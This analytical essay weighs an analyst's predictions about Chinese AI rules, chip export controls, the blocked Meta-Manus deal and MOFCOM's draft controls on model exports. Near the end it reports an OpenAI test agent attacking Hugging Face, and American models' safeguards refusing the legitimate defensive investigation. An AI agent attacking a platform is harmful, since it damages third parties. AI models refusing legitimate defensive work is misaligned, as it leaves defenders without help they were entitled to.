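Schaefer made her predictions about the generative AI rule within weeks of the draft, and the final version appeared that July, so they are easy to check. (She later dated the interview to March 2023, but the draft did not exist then.)

Developers had to respect copyright, get people's consent before using their personal information, and guarantee that their training data was authentic, accurate, objective and diverse. Schaefer pointed out that nobody could guarantee this of data from the open internet, which OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT, and that Chinese companies would be unable to compete legally with foreign ones. She expected the Chinese companies to complain to the CAC, and thought the final text would show where they had done so. Daum also objected to the copyright clause, because it banned data that infringed copyright when it was unsettled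 whether training on someone's work infringes copyright at all.

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Generative AI products serving the public in China | The same, with an explicit exemption for research and internal use |
| Quality of training data | Developers must guarantee it | Developers must take effective steps to improve it |
| Copyright in training data | No infringing content | No infringement of others' lawful rights |
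| Output | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Act promptly, for example by retraining, with no fixed deadline |
| Before launch | Security assessment and registration for all public services | The same, but only for services that could influence public opinion |

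Sheehan called the final version "significantly less restrictive". Schaefer had correctly identified the clause that would have to change, and the CAC replaced the guarantee in it with a duty to make an effort. The copyright clause changed little, so Daum's objection still applied.

It is harder to show that industry pushback was the reason. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Angela Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, points to other reasons, including China's weak economy in 2023 and American restrictions on AI chips, both of which gave Beijing less reason to be strict. Companies may well have complained, but they also seem to have had allies inside the government. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies signed the final measures, including the NDRC and the science ministry, which are responsible for promoting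 growth and research.

Schaefer's other prediction was less accurate, judging by figures she published two years later. She had expected Chinese companies to use generative AI mainly for narrow business purposes in the short to medium term. A car maker, for instance, could train a model on its own customer data, and regulators could easily check it. For Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, she compiled the CAC's registration records up to April 2025 and found 3,739 generative tools. About 55% were either general-purpose or made images, sound and video. Only 222 were for education, 203 for healthcare and 88 for industry. She concluded that competition had not yet moved far into particular sectors.

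The records are an imperfect test. They cover only tools for the public, so they would not include the car maker's internal model, and the final measures had exempted that kind of use anyway. The general categories also include simple products such as voice changers, and Schaefer had an AI model sort the tools and checked only 500 of the results. She had also said that her prediction depended on the final text. Still, regulators were approving 250 to 300 new public tools a month, which she had not expected. Daum came closer when he said that AI content would keep spreading on Chinese social media because people wanted it, and that officials would mostly step in when it caused trouble.

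### How much the rules protect users

On the same podcast, Schaefer objected to people who dismiss the consumer protections in Chinese internet rules as cover for censorship. She said that most of these rules contain both, and that the protections are often "strong and genuine". On paper, Chinese users have far more privacy protection than Americans.

Zhang disagrees, at least about AI. She writes that the generative AI measures and local AI laws "offer little protective value to the Chinese public" and mainly signal to companies and officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow. The state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it is reluctant to restrain them. Harms such as discrimination and job losses have not yet threatened political stability. She worries that this leniency could lead to accidents or even disasters.

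Schaefer and Zhang disagree partly because they are looking at different rules. Schaefer's best examples are privacy law and the recommendation rule, which give users definite rights against companies. Zhang is writing about measures that the CAC had just weakened. Sheehan's account partly supports both. Information control was a central aim of all three AI rules, but public anger also led to real protections for workers in the first. Users seem to do well when the state shares their interest or enough of them complain, and less well when protecting them would slow an industry Beijing wants.

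Zhang also notes that China is the only country to require a security assessment before such services launch. The requirement isn't lenient, but it protects the government from unwelcome speech more than it protects users from bad products. Enforcement figures would be more informative than the wording of the rules, particularly figures on how often users have obtained an explanation or compensation from a company.

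Older laws have provided some protection. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes a recent case in Hangzhou, where a company decided that AI could do much of an employee's work, offered him a lower-paid job and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled the dismissal illegal and ordered the company to compensate him.

### AI companions, agents and a possible AI law

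By November 2023, when Schaefer gave an interview to The Diplomat, the debate had widened to international rules, including China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Within China, regulators continued to write separate rules for each technology, an approach that Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls "small-incision". In 2026 they turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users, and AI companions, which simulate a friend or partner. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Sarah Zhao sees a shift from broad principles to detailed operating requirements.

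The companion rule went through much the same process as the generative AI measures. The CAC published a draft in December 2025. Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* that the draft could impose significant new burdens on developers. The final version came out on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. It was softer overall than the draft but stricter on protecting children, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

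This is a second Chinese draft that turned out to be an opening position, which is how Schaefer had advised listeners to treat the first. It also counts somewhat against Zhang's view, because the CAC made concessions to industry while still protecting the users it was most concerned about. An article on the American law site Just Security recommends that the United States learn from the rule and treat emotional dependency as a risk for adults as well as children.

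The comprehensive AI law that Sheehan expected in 2023 had not appeared by June 2026. ChinaFile describes three drafts by legal scholars, two of which address the copyright question that Daum raised. One would let developers train on legally obtained works if this did not unreasonably harm the owners. The other would let developers use published works without permission but require most developers to pay. The government may ignore both, although a scholars' draft from 2019 influenced the privacy law it passed two years later.

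Schaefer has recently said more about AI models than about the services built on them. On the Trivium China podcast in July 2026, she discussed how Beijing was trying to balance the competitiveness of Chinese models, their security risks and the state's control over them. By then officials were also considering whether companies should be free to release their models abroad.

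## Controls on chips, companies and AI models crossing the border

The US government began restricting China's access to American technology years before the Chinese government worried much about losing its own AI technology. Schaefer has followed both governments' controls and thinks both tend to overdo them.

### American controls on chips

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan, which Schaefer discussed on the Trivium China podcast eight days later. She liked its plans for data centres and energy, but thought deregulating AI was dangerous. She thought the main change was in chip policy. The Biden administration had tried to keep advanced AI chips from China and to cap how many other countries could buy. The new plan was to sell American chips almost everywhere but keep the best ones from China, so that Chinese developers would get enough computing power to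 lose interest in Chinese chips, but not enough to catch up.

Schaefer thought this would have worked if Washington had started with it. Chinese officials had spent years pleading with companies to replace Windows, Android and Oracle's databases, but companies had kept buying American products because it was easier than developing their own. In her account, this changed in 2018, when American controls on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei forced Chinese firms to do their own research. Washington kept adding restrictions but never told Beijing what it could do to get them lifted. By 2025 Beijing knew that the United States could cut off any chip it sold, so new sales would not end the drive for self-sufficiency.

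Supporters of the controls answer that nobody can measure how far China would have got without them. Schaefer had heard this argument in Washington and said the people making it had not been in China in 2018 to feel the political mood change. Her experience is good evidence that Chinese companies became more motivated, but weaker evidence that they became more capable, since making advanced chips still requires machines they cannot import. She gave no figures for the growth in research spending. Beijing had also set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, before the controls she blames.

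The case for controls also depends on timing. If AI is improving quickly, a shortage of computing power now may hurt China more than having its own chips later will help it. In July 2026 Schaefer described Chinese AI firms pleading for as many foreign chips as they could get, which suggests the shortage was real. Jordan Schneider, who runs the ChinaTalk newsletter, discusses computing power as the real contest in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*.

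Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the US National Security Council until 2024, assesses common objections to export controls in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. The episode also covers reports of a Chinese prototype of an extreme ultraviolet machine, which prints the most advanced chips. A prototype would support Schaefer's view of China's determination, though it is far from a factory full of working machines. In *Emergency Pod*, another conversation with McGuire, Schneider (2026) raises the complaint that loopholes left chips "free to be sent to China". If that complaint is right, China's progress is weak evidence of what tighter controls could do.

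Supporters of the controls cannot prove that they caused China's shortage of advanced chips either, because the same comparison is missing. Schaefer's narrower claim, that Washington loosened the controls too late, has held up better. When Washington later approved sales of Nvidia chips, Beijing put self-sufficiency first and delayed letting its companies buy them. Schaefer had predicted this response, though she thought it was a mistake.

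She also doubted that the plan's enforcement measures would work. The administration wanted chipmakers to build location trackers into their chips, so that officials could detect smuggling without following every sale. Schaefer pointed out that Washington had spent years worrying about hidden access in Chinese cars and port cranes, and was now asking Beijing to accept tracking devices in its own data centres. On the day she spoke, the CAC had summoned Nvidia over possible security risks in its chips. In the plan, the administration also threatened allies with tariffs and the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. She warned that pressing allies too hard could make them stop cooperating.

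China published its own plan on 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It proposed international rules, with the United Nations in charge, and promised to include poorer countries. Schaefer thought the plan disingenuous, because China had little history of taking risks for weaker states. She did not expect countries such as India, Japan or Brazil to support either plan.

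### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that plans and carries out office work. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, began in Beijing in 2022 and moved to Singapore in June 2025. Meta announced on 29 December that it would buy the business, for a reported $2 billion to $2.5 billion.

Trivium China's *Will Beijing meddle in the Meta-Manus deal?* republishes the firm's warning of 9 January 2026, with what Trivium called minor changes, so outsiders can now check it. The warning was not a bold forecast, because MOFCOM had announced on 8 January that it would investigate whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment.

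The analysts thought Beijing was worried that other founders might copy Manus's move. Manus had built its product on other companies' models, so it probably had no core technology that China feared losing. They also thought Manus had left mainly because Chinese customers would not pay much for software, a problem that controls could not fix. Cui Fan, a trade law professor who advises MOFCOM, put more weight on American limits on investment in Chinese AI, which had given Manus a reason to cut its ties with China.

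Trivium expected officials to use the technology export rules, which they had also used to block the forced sale of TikTok. Chinese companies need approval to transfer certain software abroad, so regulators could ask what Manus's Chinese companies had sent to Singapore. Trivium stressed that Beijing was "not reviewing the acquisition itself", and thought the deal was probably still negotiable.

But on 27 April the NDRC's foreign investment review office prohibited the acquisition itself. Trivium had been right that the government would intervene but wrong about the main tool it would use. In Trivium's defence, the rules MOFCOM had listed in January did not include the investment review. Trivium's forecast of a negotiation is harder to judge. A colleague of Schaefer's suspected that officials had agreed terms with both companies before the announcement. If he was right, there was a negotiation,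 but by the end it was about how to undo the sale.

Schaefer analyzed the one-sentence order that week in Trivium China's *Beijing Unwinds the Meta-Manus Deal*. She first noted that the NDRC cited "laws and regulations" without naming any, whereas the CAC's equally short notice on DiDi had named the laws behind its review. She inferred that officials were unsure of their legal basis and wanted to keep their options open.

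Officials used the phrase "Manus project", and Schaefer thought they might have avoided "company" because they were thinking of a collection of algorithms, know-how and people that someone could export illegally. That would allow a second case under the export laws, which carry criminal penalties. But the NDRC has long called the investments it reviews "projects", so the word may just be habit.

The office's name was much better evidence, because it led Schaefer to the 2020 review measures. These require foreign buyers and Chinese companies to declare certain deals in sensitive sectors before completing them. The NDRC and MOFCOM then decide whether to carry out a full review, much as an American government committee screens foreign purchases of American companies. If a deal has already gone through, they can order the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment. Schaefer's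 team found no sign that the office had ever handled a case this prominent.

The measures cover only investments within China, and Meta was buying a Singaporean company. Cui suggested how they might still apply. By his account, a Cayman Islands company owned both the Singapore business and a Hong Kong company. The Hong Kong company owned a foreign-owned enterprise in mainland China, which owned Butterfly Effect. If Meta bought into the Cayman company, control of the mainland company would change too, so the measures would cover the deal and the parties should have declared it. This was Cui's guess, and the NDRC had not confirmed it.

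Meta did not seem to be fighting the order in its first week. Schaefer thought the threat of an export case might be one reason, since many of Manus's staff were Chinese citizens and could face prosecution. The review measures contain no fines, but she thought penalties might still follow weeks or months later. Her account dates from that first week, so it does not cover whether the companies completed the reversal or what it cost them.

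She pointed out that the order could undo one sale but could not stop a more important company, such as the AI developer DeepSeek, from moving its technology abroad. She expected regulators to spend the next five to ten years adding points at which they could refuse approval. This was a risk for Beijing, because some founders were already saying that anyone who hoped to sell to a foreign buyer should start the company outside China.

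### Three aims for open-weight models

By July 2026 officials were discussing controls on the models themselves. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, they had not decided anything, and their options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. Schaefer said on the Trivium China podcast that month that officials were trying to balance three aims.

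Beijing wanted Chinese models to stay competitive. Companies around the world were looking for cheap AI that they could run and control themselves, and Schaefer saw few American models that met this demand. Beijing had hoped for a Chinese alternative to American technology for 15 years, and a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up an opportunity it might not get again.

Officials also worried about security, because a developer can withdraw a dangerous model that runs only on its own servers but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Someone might use a Chinese model to attack Chinese infrastructure, or to attack another country and get Beijing blamed for it. The third aim was controllability. The Manus sale had shown regulators that they might lose valuable technology before they had rules to stop it, and they did not know what foreign companies could extract from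 a downloadable model.

Schaefer guessed that Beijing would let anyone use a new model online immediately but require a strict security assessment or a licence before its developer released the weights. She thought MOFCOM could do this with either of two lists. The dual-use list covers goods with both civilian and military uses and is the basis of China's licences for rare earth exports. The other is a catalogue of banned and restricted technologies, which MOFCOM runs with the science ministry and had used in the TikTok case. She leaned slightly towards the dual-use list, though she wondered whether posting weights online would legally count as an export.

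She thought either list would be a terrible tool, because the policy could go wrong in four ways:

- MOFCOM might approve models too slowly. Its rare earth licences had run late even when everyone involved wanted the sale to go ahead, and AI changes much faster than the minerals trade.
- Its officials did not know what made a model safe. With data exports, she said, officials without a clear definition of safe data had stopped approving anything, since nobody wanted to be responsible for a mistake.
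- Leaders might become so worried about losing technology that they kept all weights in China.
- A serious cyberattack could frighten both governments into locking everything down.

She also imagined a future in which the first of these hardly mattered. If most companies soon choose an adequate model and keep it for a couple of years, they may not care that the next one is six months late.

### What MOFCOM did in October

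On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI. MOFCOM's official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November and required companies to register exports of the listed technologies from the day of the notice until the revised catalogue takes effect.

The ministries would ban 14 of the 40 technologies outright and require licences for the other 26. The bans include tools that use AI to generate malicious code and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the licence requirement covers models with more than 2 trillion parameters. In Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), an article for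 the state news agency Xinhua, a MOFCOM spokesperson explains how the rules would apply abroad.

| What a company does abroad | Treatment under the October draft |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model through an app, a website or a connection to other software | No export licence |
| Uses technology that is already open or published | No export licence |
| Releases new restricted technology as open source | Licence, almost automatic on filing |
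| Runs a restricted model on its own overseas cloud | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs a restricted model on other servers abroad | Licence |
| Exports a banned technology | Not allowed |

Schaefer had correctly distinguished online access to a model from transfer of the model itself, and the catalogue was one of her two lists. The draft also answers her question about weights, since the ministries treat open-sourcing restricted technology as an export. She had expected a strict assessment before any release, but the ministries proposed something close to a formality. Two weeks earlier, Fedasiuk (2026) had predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. He may still be right, because the ministries could later make the licences harder to get without building a new system.

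The delays she feared have not appeared so far. By 22 October, DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), which cites an account linked to the state broadcaster. Registration took six days at most. But these two companies are a small and favourable sample, and registering is easier than getting a licence.

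MOFCOM also partly avoided her second problem. The ministry's spokesperson said in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that most of the new entries had specific technical thresholds. An official can count a model's parameters without knowing whether it is safe. But size is a rough guide to danger, and automatic licences are granted without any test. Schaefer had called safeguards on open releases "desperately needed", but the ministries proposed few beyond the bans on the most dangerous technologies.

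The change is larger for companies like Manus. The registration rule applies when the owner or actual controller of a technology in China becomes foreign, and it covers exports already under way. A founder planning a similar sale would now have to notify MOFCOM first if the technology is on the list. Schaefer had predicted this kind of checkpoint in April, and it uses the technology export rules that Trivium had expected in January.

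China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed on 2 November. A news search found no final version after the comment period ended.

### American demand for Chinese models

Meanwhile, American officials were looking for ways to keep Chinese models out. In 2025 Schaefer noticed that the AI Action Plan directed the Commerce Department to test them for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and she expected the results to become grounds for bans. A year later, officials were complaining about distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. After the Chinese developer Moonshot released its strong Kimi K3 model in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. In November officials were still warning that some distillation could violate intellectual property protections, according to International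 Business Times' *China Turns To American AI To Train Its Own Models* (2026).

Schaefer thought Washington had decided to act against Chinese models before it had found a reason. She thought American companies were using them because they were cheap, controllable and good enough, and would have bought American models on the same terms. "I do not care at all if it's a Chinese model or not," she said. She compared the proposed restrictions with the 2024 ban on software from Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company. She thought the ban had worked because Americans wanted little other Russian software, but that China would keep producing models people wanted. According to an article in Lawfare, sanctions can restrict what Chinese developers obtain but don't remove the government rewards that encourage them.

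The security case against Chinese models is separate from the dispute over copying. Companies that download the weights can keep their data off Chinese servers, but they still have to trust a model whose training they cannot fully inspect. In 2025 Schaefer said that DeepSeek seemed to censor its online service with a filter that the downloadable version lacked. But the downloaded model still tended to repeat official views on China because its training data included official material. A hidden flaw would be worse than a political bias, particularly if many companies had built products on the same model.

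Schaefer also saw a security argument for tools that users can control. In July 2026, an OpenAI test agent attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with American models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Schaefer also found this frightening. A model that will help any defender will probably help attackers too.

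American companies choose these models because of supply and price, but those reasons don't show that the choice is safe for everyone else. A company saves money by using a Chinese model, while the victims of an attack that uses the model may have had no part in the decision. Schaefer is more convincing when she argues that restrictions will fail without a cheap American substitute. Polk added that a ban would be hard to enforce once the files were on the internet.
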